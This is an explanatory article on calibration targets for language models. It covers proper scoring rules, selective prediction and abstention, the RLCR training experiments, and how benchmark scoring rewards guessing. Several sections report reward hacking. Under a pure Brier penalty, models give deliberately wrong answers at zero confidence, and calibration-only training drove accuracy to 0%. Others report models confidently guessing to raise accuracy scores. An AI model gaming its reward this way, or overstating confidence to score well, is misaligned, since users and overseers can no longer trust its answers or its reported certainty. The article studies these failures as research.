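# Asymmetric calibration targets when only confident errors are costly

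## Confidence, calibration and the choice to abstain

Many AI systems can attach a probability to the answers they give. For example, a language model, a program that produces text after learning from large amounts of it, may give the name of a novel's author with a stated confidence of 90%. Since 2025 several research groups have trained language models to make these confidence statements more accurate. This training needs a target, which defines what counts as a good confidence statement. The obvious target is accuracy at every level of confidence, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten and those given with 30% confidence are right three times in ten.

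Some wrong confidence numbers do more harm than others, however. People tend to act on a confident answer and to check or ignore a hesitant one, so an error at 95% confidence can lead to a bad decision, while an error at 30% mostly wastes a little time. The harm also depends on the subject. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. If only confident errors do harm, must a system's less confident statements also be accurate? An asymmetric calibration target holds some confidence statements to a stricter standard than others.

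Confidence here means the probability a system states that its answer is correct. Calibration is the match between that probability and the share of answers that turn out correct. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as calibrated if, whenever it takes the value p, the event happens in 100 · p percent of cases. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single answer given at 80% can turn out right or wrong even if 80% was the correct probability. Out of a thousand answers at 80%, about 800 should be right. If only 650 are, the system is overconfident at that level, and if 900 are, it is underconfident.

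A calibrated system can still be useless. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) mentions the case of a model that gives every input the same average probability. If a model gets 60% of trivia questions right and says "60%" after each answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user tell which answers are right.

Researchers obtain the confidence number in different ways. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model write out a figure after its reasoning. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the model's internal scores for the replies "True" and "False". The result is strictly an internal score and not a statement, but the same definitions apply once the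 researchers have rescaled it to a probability.

Confidence in an answer also differs from the probability of an event, although the literature uses the word "confidence" for both. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient whose true chance of developing cancer is 30%. A system that must answer yes or no should answer no, with 70% confidence. The 30% may matter much more to the doctor, since it could change the patient's care. When there are only two possible outcomes, each number can be calculated by subtracting the other from 100%. But if a model answers an open question with "1848" at 30% confidence, that number doesn't show how the remaining 70% is divided among other answers.

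A developer who sets an asymmetric target that tolerates inaccuracy at the bottom of the scale needs to know whether the scale measures the probability of an event or confidence in an answer. For example, a forecast that gives an engine a 2% chance of failing assigns the event a low probability, but it also implies 98% confidence in the answer "the engine will not fail". If the engine does fail, the forecast was a confident error.

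### Abstention, coverage and selective risk

An unsure system can also abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Language models have often failed to do this even when asked to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. But a system that declines a question it would probably have got right is underclaiming, just as if it had stated too low a confidence.

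Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Its results are described by coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those it answers. Neither means much alone. A system that answers one easy question in a hundred can have a selective risk of zero. Terven and colleagues note that a system that abstains on everything has a coverage of zero and an undefined selective risk.

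A small example shows how the two move together. A model answers five questions with confidences 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The first, second and fourth answers are correct, and the third and fifth are wrong. The threshold starts high enough that only the first answer passes, and is then lowered to admit one more answer at a time.

| Lowest confidence let through | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
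|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 2/5 |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage moves in steps of 1/N when there are N answers and no ties in confidence, so each step here is 1/5. Risk stays at zero at first, then rises to 1/3, falls to 1/4 and rises to 2/5. It falls at the fourth answer because that answer, given at 0.6 confidence, was correct, which lowers the error rate after the model's mistake at 0.8. Over a very large set of answers from a calibrated model, risk would not fall as coverage grew, because each batch of answers added by lowering the threshold would contain a larger share of errors than the batch before.

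El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace the trade-off to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. They name medical diagnosis as a natural use, since a system there can often pass some cases on. A common way to use the curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adopts, is to set a maximum acceptable risk and find the greatest coverage that stays within it. With the five answers above, a maximum risk of 10% allows two answers and a maximum of 25% allows four.

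Changing the confidence threshold trades coverage, the share of questions answered, against accuracy on those answers, but a better confidence signal can improve both. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge whether a language model's trivia answers were correct. Compared with a filter that used the model's own recalibrated confidence, it raised mean coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%.

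Five answers are too few to show whether the model is calibrated. Its confidences add up to 3.55, so a calibrated model would get about three and a half answers right on average. This one got three, and the difference is too small to be evidence either way. The wrong answer at 0.8 doesn't show miscalibration either, since one in five answers at that level should be wrong.

### Why the true probability is the best report

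Training or rewarding accurate confidence requires a score that a system cannot improve by misreporting its confidence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with first taking up this problem, in 1950, and McCarthy with first stating the general concept clearly, in 1956. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Some writers treat the score as a penalty to minimize and others as a reward to maximize, which changes only the sign.

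A simple scoring rule can encourage overconfidence. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct, stating 0.8 gives an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Stating 1 lowers the expected penalty to 0.2, even though it overstates the chance that the answer is correct.

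The Brier score repairs this by squaring the distance. Let p be the true chance that the answer is correct and q the confidence stated. With probability p the answer is correct and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it is wrong and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), doesn't contain q, so the reported probability doesn't affect it. The first term is a square that is zero when q = p and positive for every other q. The true probability is therefore the single best report, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. When p = 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.17 for reporting 0.7 or 0.9, and 0.20 for reporting 1.

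The proof shows that exaggerating confidence worsens a model's average score over many questions. On any one question, reporting a confidence of 1 still earns a better score than reporting less if the answer turns out to be correct.

In the five-answer example the penalties are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, with a mean of about 0.18. The single wrong answer at 0.8 accounts for some 70% of the total, so even this symmetric rule penalizes confident errors heavily. A constant confidence of 0.6 would match the model's success rate on these questions exactly, but the mean penalty would rise to 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards distinguishing likely successes from likely failures. For this reason, Terven and colleagues warn against reading every improvement in the score as better calibration.

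### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, honest reports get the best expected score, but the penalties for different kinds of dishonest report can still be very asymmetric. "Asymmetry" has at least three meanings in this literature, and an argument for one kind often doesn't support another.

One form of asymmetry concerns which confidence levels matter. A clinic that acts only on answers above 0.9 needs answers given at 0.95 to be right 95% of the time, but may not care whether answers given at 0.4 are right 40% or 50% of the time. On this view, overconfidence and underconfidence are equally bad, but errors at lower confidence levels matter less. A designer can build this preference into a proper scoring rule by choosing how much weight each decision threshold gets. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally.

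Another concerns whether overstating confidence is penalized more than understating it by the same amount. The Brier score penalizes both equally, as the figures for 0.9 and 0.7 show. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that penalize them unequally but remain strictly proper. One rule gives a reward of c for a correct answer at confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. When the true chance of being correct is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives the highest average reward, about 0.478. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.439 and reporting 0.7 gives 0.459, so overstating by 0.1 loses about twice as much reward as understating by 0.1.

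Measurements can also be asymmetric. *BAS* (2026) presents a score for language models' confidence that mainly penalizes overconfident errors. The extreme case is a one-sided objective, a training target or test that penalizes overclaiming but not underclaiming.

The remaining meaning concerns the outcome in the world, and whether a false alarm or a miss is worse. In the standard treatment, given by Dimitriadis and colleagues, a rational decision maker acts when the probability of the event exceeds a level θ, where θ/(1 − θ) is the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. Suppose that missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless follow-up scan. Then the ratio is 1/4 and θ is 0.2, so the patient with a 30% chance of cancer gets the scan, even though "no cancer" is more likely.

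Here the asymmetry affects only the decision, which depends on an accurate forecast of 30%. If the forecast is also inflated because misses are terrible, a doctor who has already lowered the threshold to 0.2 counts the harm of a miss twice and scans too many people.

When some wrong answers do more harm than others, there is reason to care more about calibration at some confidence levels, because the difference in harm determines the decision threshold. Preferring confidence estimates that err in one direction takes more than unequal harm alone. It requires a further premise, such as that every estimate will be somewhat off and that being off on one side is disastrous.

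### How a score becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses such formulas to train a model. The model answers a question several times, a program scores each response, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make responses with better scores more likely. In most of Terven and colleagues' training runs, for example, the model produced eight responses at a time, and the procedure measured how far each response's score was above or below the average of the other seven. Over thousands of responses, this pushes the model towards whatever behaviour gets the highest average score, whether or not the designer intended it.

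If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so training doesn't reward the model for stating it accurately. Damani and colleagues add that this encourages guessing, because a lucky guess scores the same as a known answer and an abstention scores the same as an error. *SanSi* (2026) makes a related point about a model that spreads probability over a fixed set of options. The average 1-or-0 reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so training on it improves the choice of answer but makes the probabilities less accurate. Subtracting the stated probability from the reward makes the learning follow the Brier score instead.

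When the score includes confidence, training pushes the model's stated confidence toward its actual accuracy, as the proof implies. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, responses that claim 0.9 incur an average Brier penalty of 0.33, while those that claim 0.6 incur 0.24. Over many such questions, training makes the 0.6 claim more common. Other proper scoring rules can have the same effect. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic one.

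Terven and colleagues observe that the incentive a scoring rule supplies does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of success. A model can also exploit the rule in a way that a weather forecaster cannot, because it chooses its answer as well as its confidence. Under a pure Brier penalty, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, receives a penalty of zero, the best possible score. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for deliberately answering wrongly or giving up, with low confidence, because the reward favors it.

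### Four positions

The literature supports four positions on how accurate a system's lower confidence statements need to be. The first is that calibration should hold at every level, so that 30% means 30% as reliably as 90% means 90%. Damani and colleagues train for this by combining a reward for correctness with a Brier penalty. The second asks for reliability only above a threshold, so the system should answer when its chance of being right is high enough for the stakes and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues, in their 2026 article, want tests to reward this behaviour. The third keeps the scoring rule proper, so that honest reporting earns the best expected score at every confidence level, but puts most of the weight on the levels where the stakes are high. Tan and colleagues supply much of the mathematics for this approach. The fourth is deliberate underconfidence, which Allikivi,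 Järve and Kull (2024) propose in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*. They argue that because no estimate is perfect, and a slight overestimate can be ruinous where a slight underestimate is only wasteful, the system should state a number that the true probability is unlikely to fall below.

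## The case for calibration at every confidence level

The best argument for making confidence accurate at every level is that a developer who releases a language model to the public doesn't know what each user will do with its answers, or how much a wrong answer will harm them. An accurate probability leaves the decision to the user, who knows the consequences. If only some confidence levels are accurate, the model helps only the users whose decisions depend on those levels.

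### Two users of one model

Suppose a student and a pharmacist ask one model the same 1,000 questions about medicines, and each can either rely on an answer or look it up. Both gain one unit by relying on a correct answer and nothing by looking it up. The student loses 1.5 units by relying on a wrong answer, and the pharmacist loses 19. The student should therefore rely on answers with more than a 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 chance of being correct, and the pharmacist on answers with more than a 19/20 = 0.95 chance.

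The model is calibrated and gives 400 answers at 0.97 confidence, 300 at 0.8 and 300 at 0.4. The student relies on the 700 answers above 0.6, of which 628 are right and 72 wrong, and gains 628 − 1.5 × 72 = 520 units. The pharmacist relies on the 400 answers at 0.97, of which 388 are right and 12 wrong, and gains 388 − 19 × 12 = 160 units. The table compares these gains with those from a model that doesn't show its confidence and abstains below a threshold the developer picked.

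| What the model provides | Student's gain | Pharmacist's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, with calibrated confidence | 520 | 160 |
| Only the answers above 0.95 | 370 | 160 |
| Only the answers above 0.6 | 520 | −740 |

No single threshold suits both users. The student loses 150 units with the strict one, and the pharmacist would do better without the model than with the lenient one.

Inaccurate confidence in the middle of the scale can also hurt the student without affecting the pharmacist. If the model stated 0.5 for the answers that are right 80% of the time, the student would look up 300 answers that were worth relying on and lose 150 units. If it stated 0.65 for the answers that are right 40% of the time, the student would rely on 300 answers that weren't worth relying on and lose another 150.

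The penalty for a wrong answer can also change. If a colleague starts double-checking the pharmacist's work, it might fall to 3 units, which lowers the threshold to 0.75. The pharmacist can start that same day to rely on answers with a stated probability of 0.8. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, note that a model trained to abstain under one fixed penalty for errors generally needs retraining when the penalty changes. They avoid this by training a model to follow a threshold given in the prompt. But each user must then set a threshold before the model answers, whereas a stated probability lets the student and the pharmacist use the same response.

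### What calibration guarantees

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) gives two guarantees for any user who takes perfectly calibrated probabilities at face value. The first, "no surprises", is that the user's average loss equals the average loss they expected from the probabilities. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning the stated probabilities into actions would have done better. On average, the student gains the 520 units they expected, and they can't improve on this by relying on more or fewer of the answers.

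These guarantees cover only the use of the numbers that the model provides, so even the trivia model that always says "60%" satisfies both.

Real systems are never perfectly calibrated, so the argument also depends on a limit to the harm that small errors can do. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves such a limit for forecasts of yes-or-no events. Calibration error here is the gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which the event then happened, averaged over all forecasts. Compared with someone who knows only how often the event happens overall, a user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 loses at most four times this error per decision. If the average gap is 0.02, the limit is 0.08 per decision, whichever errors harm the user most.

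A good score on one scoring rule doesn't give the same protection, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with an example that uses the Brier score. In terms of weather, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who only says 0% or 100% is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry ones. The average Brier penalty is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 for saying 50% every day. Now suppose a user bets on the weather each day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on a dry day wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so the user should bet on rain whenever its chance is at least 10%. A user who ignores the forecasts and bets on rain every day makes 0.4 a day on average, while one who trusts them makes only 0.3. If the forecaster had said 20% and 80%, the true frequencies, the trusting user would also have bet on rain every day and made 0.4.

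This protection does not require strict calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues take a forecaster who correctly says 50% every time and nudge each forecast by a different tiny amount towards the outcome. No two forecasts are now the same, so each one is compared with a single outcome and the measured calibration error is enormous, yet no user is worse off. The argument from unknown costs therefore supports requiring only that every user can safely act on the forecasts, which is a slightly looser target than strict calibration. Even this target may not satisfy every user. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) observes that some users could do better with their own learning algorithm than the existing guarantees promise them.

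### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

The main attempt to train a language model for this target is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the Brier penalty, which comes to 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81.

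The stated confidence affects only the Brier penalty, so honesty is still the best policy. For an answer with a true chance p of being correct, the average penalty is then p(1 − p), and the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

If a model earns one point for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. With honest confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.25 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Under the Brier penalty alone, they would earn −0.25 and −0.21, so the model would do better by choosing the less likely answer. One point is the smallest reward for correctness that makes the likelier answer earn more in every case. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that correct and wrong answers earn the same reward when given at zero confidence, and suggests that this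 weakness may make learning sensitive to the training data.

The RLCR reward can also be derived from the payoffs of users whose costs are unknown. He and colleagues consider a user with threshold t, who acts on an answer when q is at least t, gaining 1 − t if it is correct and losing t if it is wrong. (These are the student's payoffs, rescaled so that the gain and the loss add up to 1.) If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average payoff is q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, since only users with thresholds up to q act. Doubling these gives the RLCR rewards, which are 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. RLCR therefore trains a model to maximize these users' average payoff.

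### The experiments

Damani and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

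They compared RLCR with the untrained model and with a model trained on correctness alone. They also tried several ways of adding confidence scores to the correctness-trained model afterwards, including training a second language model to predict whether its answers were right. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by confidence, then averaged the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The table shows results for the models trained on HotpotQA, on that dataset and on six others that cover trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

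| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Calibration only, whole response | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
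| Calibration only, analysis and confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| Abstention | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Their accuracy differed by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about three points. RLCR's lead in calibration over the second model is much smaller, though the second model also has to be trained and run. The mathematics results were similar. RLCR and correctness-only training reached 72.7% and 72.9% accuracy, with calibration errors of 0.10 and 0.26. The second model's calibration error was also 0.10.

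An average error of 0.03 could still hide a large error at a confidence level where the model gives few answers. But Damani and colleagues also plotted accuracy against confidence for HotpotQA. The RLCR model's accuracy stayed close to its confidence across the whole scale, and many of its answers fell between 0.4 and 0.8. The model trained on correctness alone gave almost all its answers a confidence above 0.9. On the other datasets, its answers at 0.8 to 0.9 confidence were right only about 30% of the time. Neither the student nor the pharmacist could use the confidence scores that correctness-only training produced.

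Most of the improvement comes from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of what might be wrong, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The method also reduced the HotpotQA error of other models, from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

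The results on unfamiliar questions are the weak point. The average calibration error of 0.21 is less than half that of correctness-only training, but it is still large, and it combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34. Most of that was overclaiming, because a model can't underclaim by more than its accuracy, so underclaiming can account for at most 0.12. On CommonsenseQA, the model was right 91% of the time and had an error of 0.30. This error was mostly underclaiming, since overclaiming can account for at most 0.09 of it. The model's confidence seems to have stayed too close to the middle on both very hard and very easy questions. Correctness-only training had an error of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because a model that is always very confident looks well calibrated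 when the questions are easy.

The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when the researchers asked it the same question repeatedly. In a later experiment, reported in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's confidence stayed bunched at a few high values after RLCR training on mathematics, with an average calibration error of 0.31 on other kinds of question. They argue that a model which almost never states low confidence at the start of training gets few chances to learn when it should. Honest confidence at every level earns the highest expected reward under RLCR, but training doesn't always produce it.

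### Training on calibration alone, or on abstention

Damani and colleagues tested whether the model needs both parts of the reward by taking the correctness-trained model and continuing to train it on the Brier penalty alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and its calibration was perfect because its stated confidence matched its accuracy. A calibration target therefore also needs a reward for correctness, or some other protection against deliberate failure.

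One such protection, which *Rewarding Doubt* used earlier, is to let the calibration reward change only how the model writes its analysis and confidence, not its reasoning or answers. This kept accuracy at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 elsewhere. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR did better because learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other, but they note that the correctness-trained model may have been a poor starting point.

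The choice of penalty matters too. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, which has no upper limit and can outweigh the point for correctness, made the model fail on one task but not on another. In an artificial game, the model saw at most five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then had to guess the next draw. It could give an invalid answer if it was unsure. With the logarithmic penalty it gave the invalid answer almost every time and scored 0%, while with the Brier penalty it made valid guesses and scored 34.4%. On HotpotQA, the model with the logarithmic penalty reached 59.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.07.

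The abstention arm comes closest to a rival view in these experiments. The model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for saying it didn't know, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model was more likely than not to be correct. Its calibration error was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 elsewhere, slightly better than correctness-only training and much worse than RLCR. Damani and colleagues explain that this reward depends only on which side of 0.5 the model's chance of success falls, so it doesn't train the model to distinguish 0.6 from 0.95. They add that a model that abstains on hard questions also stops practising them.

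This comparison is somewhat unfair to abstention training. The model never had to state a confidence during training, and in the test the researchers told it not to abstain and then asked how confident it was. The result is good evidence that training on one threshold doesn't produce a probability that other users can apply to their own thresholds. But it barely tests how well the model decides when to abstain, which is what the reward trained it to do.

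### The objection from limited effort

Perfect calibration is unattainable, and RLCR's results on unfamiliar questions show how large the remaining error can be. It therefore seems sensible to focus on the confidence levels where errors do the most harm and to accept inaccuracy elsewhere.

When the developer knows the user's threshold, the score only has to put cases on the correct side of it. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a score can support the best decisions at one threshold even if it is wrong everywhere else. The pharmacist would lose nothing if the model stated 0.99 for the answers that are right 97% of the time and 0.1 for all the others. When the threshold is uncertain, Flores and colleagues propose calibrating the score within the range where the threshold might lie.

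But the developer must then guess where the band is, and it can be surprisingly wide. Serving just the student and the pharmacist requires a band from 0.6 to 0.95. Even a user whose decision threshold is known may need a wide one. Suppose a clinic orders a scan whenever a patient's risk of a disease is above 30%, and uses a model developed on data in which half the patients had the disease. If only 10% of the clinic's own patients have it, the model's scores are too high. Flores and colleagues give the standard correction, which assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups of patients. Here it divides the odds by nine, so a score of 0.79 corresponds to a true risk of about 30%. A developer who knows only that between 10% and 50% of a clinic's patients will have the disease must make the scores accurate from 0.3 to 0.79.

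Calibrating at every confidence level still involves some guesswork about users. A calculation by He and colleagues shows that the RLCR reward treats users' thresholds as evenly spread from 0 to 1. This assumption matters only when a model must make some errors in its stated confidence, because the reward then determines which errors it makes. A model that can always state its true chance of success serves every user best by doing so, whatever their threshold. If hardly any users act on answers with confidence below 0.5, the reward fits them poorly, because it gives half its weight to thresholds below 0.5.

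A developer can also lower the standard without choosing a band of confidence levels. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration by the most that any user with bounded payoffs could lose by trusting the forecasts, so a developer can work on reducing that loss even if it never reaches zero. For forecasts with many possible outcomes, where full calibration is especially hard, *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a feasible target that protects every user who chooses among a limited number of actions. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) studies how users should act on forecasts that are only partly calibrated.

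The objection also assumes that improving accuracy at low confidence reduces accuracy at high confidence. RLCR's experiments can't test this, because no arm applied a similar reward mainly to high-confidence answers. Without such a comparison, the case for calibration at every level is strongest for general-purpose models, whose developers know least about their users. It is much weaker for a system built for one clinic, where the developer can ask how much harm a mistake does and how common the disease is.

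## The case for reliability only above a threshold

To choose well between answering and abstaining, a system needs to determine only whether its chance of being right is above a threshold, not the exact probability. Chow derived that threshold in a 1970 paper. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives his rule in modern terms. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if that loss is higher than the loss from abstaining.

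Suppose a machine reads postcodes for a sorting office. A wrong reading costs 1 unit, a correct one costs nothing, and passing the letter to a clerk costs 0.25. If the machine's best reading has an 80% chance of being right, its expected cost is 0.2, so the machine should use it. If the chance is 70%, the expected cost is 0.3, and the letter should go to the clerk. The two choices have the same expected cost at 75%. The machine doesn't need to distinguish a 30% chance of being right from a 60% chance, because the letter goes to the clerk in both cases.

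In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues argue that tests should hold language models to the same standard.

### The penalty that matches a threshold

Tests of language models usually award points instead of charging costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and an abstention 0, and let an error cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, its average score is

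p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, the average score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining when p is above t, and worse when p is below it. The table gives the average score for answers with three different chances of being correct.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 60% chance of being correct | 80% chance | 95% chance |
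|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at the third. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1. Moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the penalty from 9 to 19, which was the pharmacist's loss from a wrong answer.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 1 − t. Damani and colleagues' abstention reward used t = 0.5 for "I don't know".

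The score discourages needless abstention as well as error. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that declines a question it has an 80% chance of getting right gives up 0.2 points on average.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Ordinary accuracy has a threshold of zero, like an exam in which a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, some possible answer has a better average score than abstaining, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the answers.

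Most influential tests work this way. The same researchers reviewed ten benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, used in prominent public rankings of models. Nine of them give no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks models to fix faults in real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses other language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a made-up answer.

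On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. O4-mini was more accurate but made more than three times as many errors. With 1 point for each correct answer and a penalty of 1 point for each error, o4-mini would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. Part of o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from its willingness to guess. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

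A few benchmarks already subtract points for errors, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more of them would be enough. Developers use scores on the main benchmarks to choose their data, model designs and training methods. A technique that prevents many false answers but also loses a few correct ones lowers nearly all of those scores. The researchers therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

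Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that better models could make abstention unnecessary. Their argument concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage can be expected to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Searching the web helps with some questions, but others have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues still reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is unsure.

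(Their proof applies to models that are "calibrated", but the word has a different meaning there. It describes a match between the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text and how common such text is in the training data. A model could fail that test and still state its confidence in its answers accurately.)

### Stating the penalty in the question

Error penalties are common in human exams, and researchers have long used them to score machines, but they usually applied the penalty after the machine had answered, so it couldn't take the penalty into account. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". A question might come with the instruction that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. Test designers then don't have to decide how harmful each error would be in real life. They can set several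 penalties and check whether the model adjusts.

The researchers tried this in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains.

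The questions were first asked without a scoring rule. The table shows the results with and without the safeguard. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
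| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced GPT-5's errors by about 30 points and its correct answers by 7 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it for GPT-5 and the other three models.

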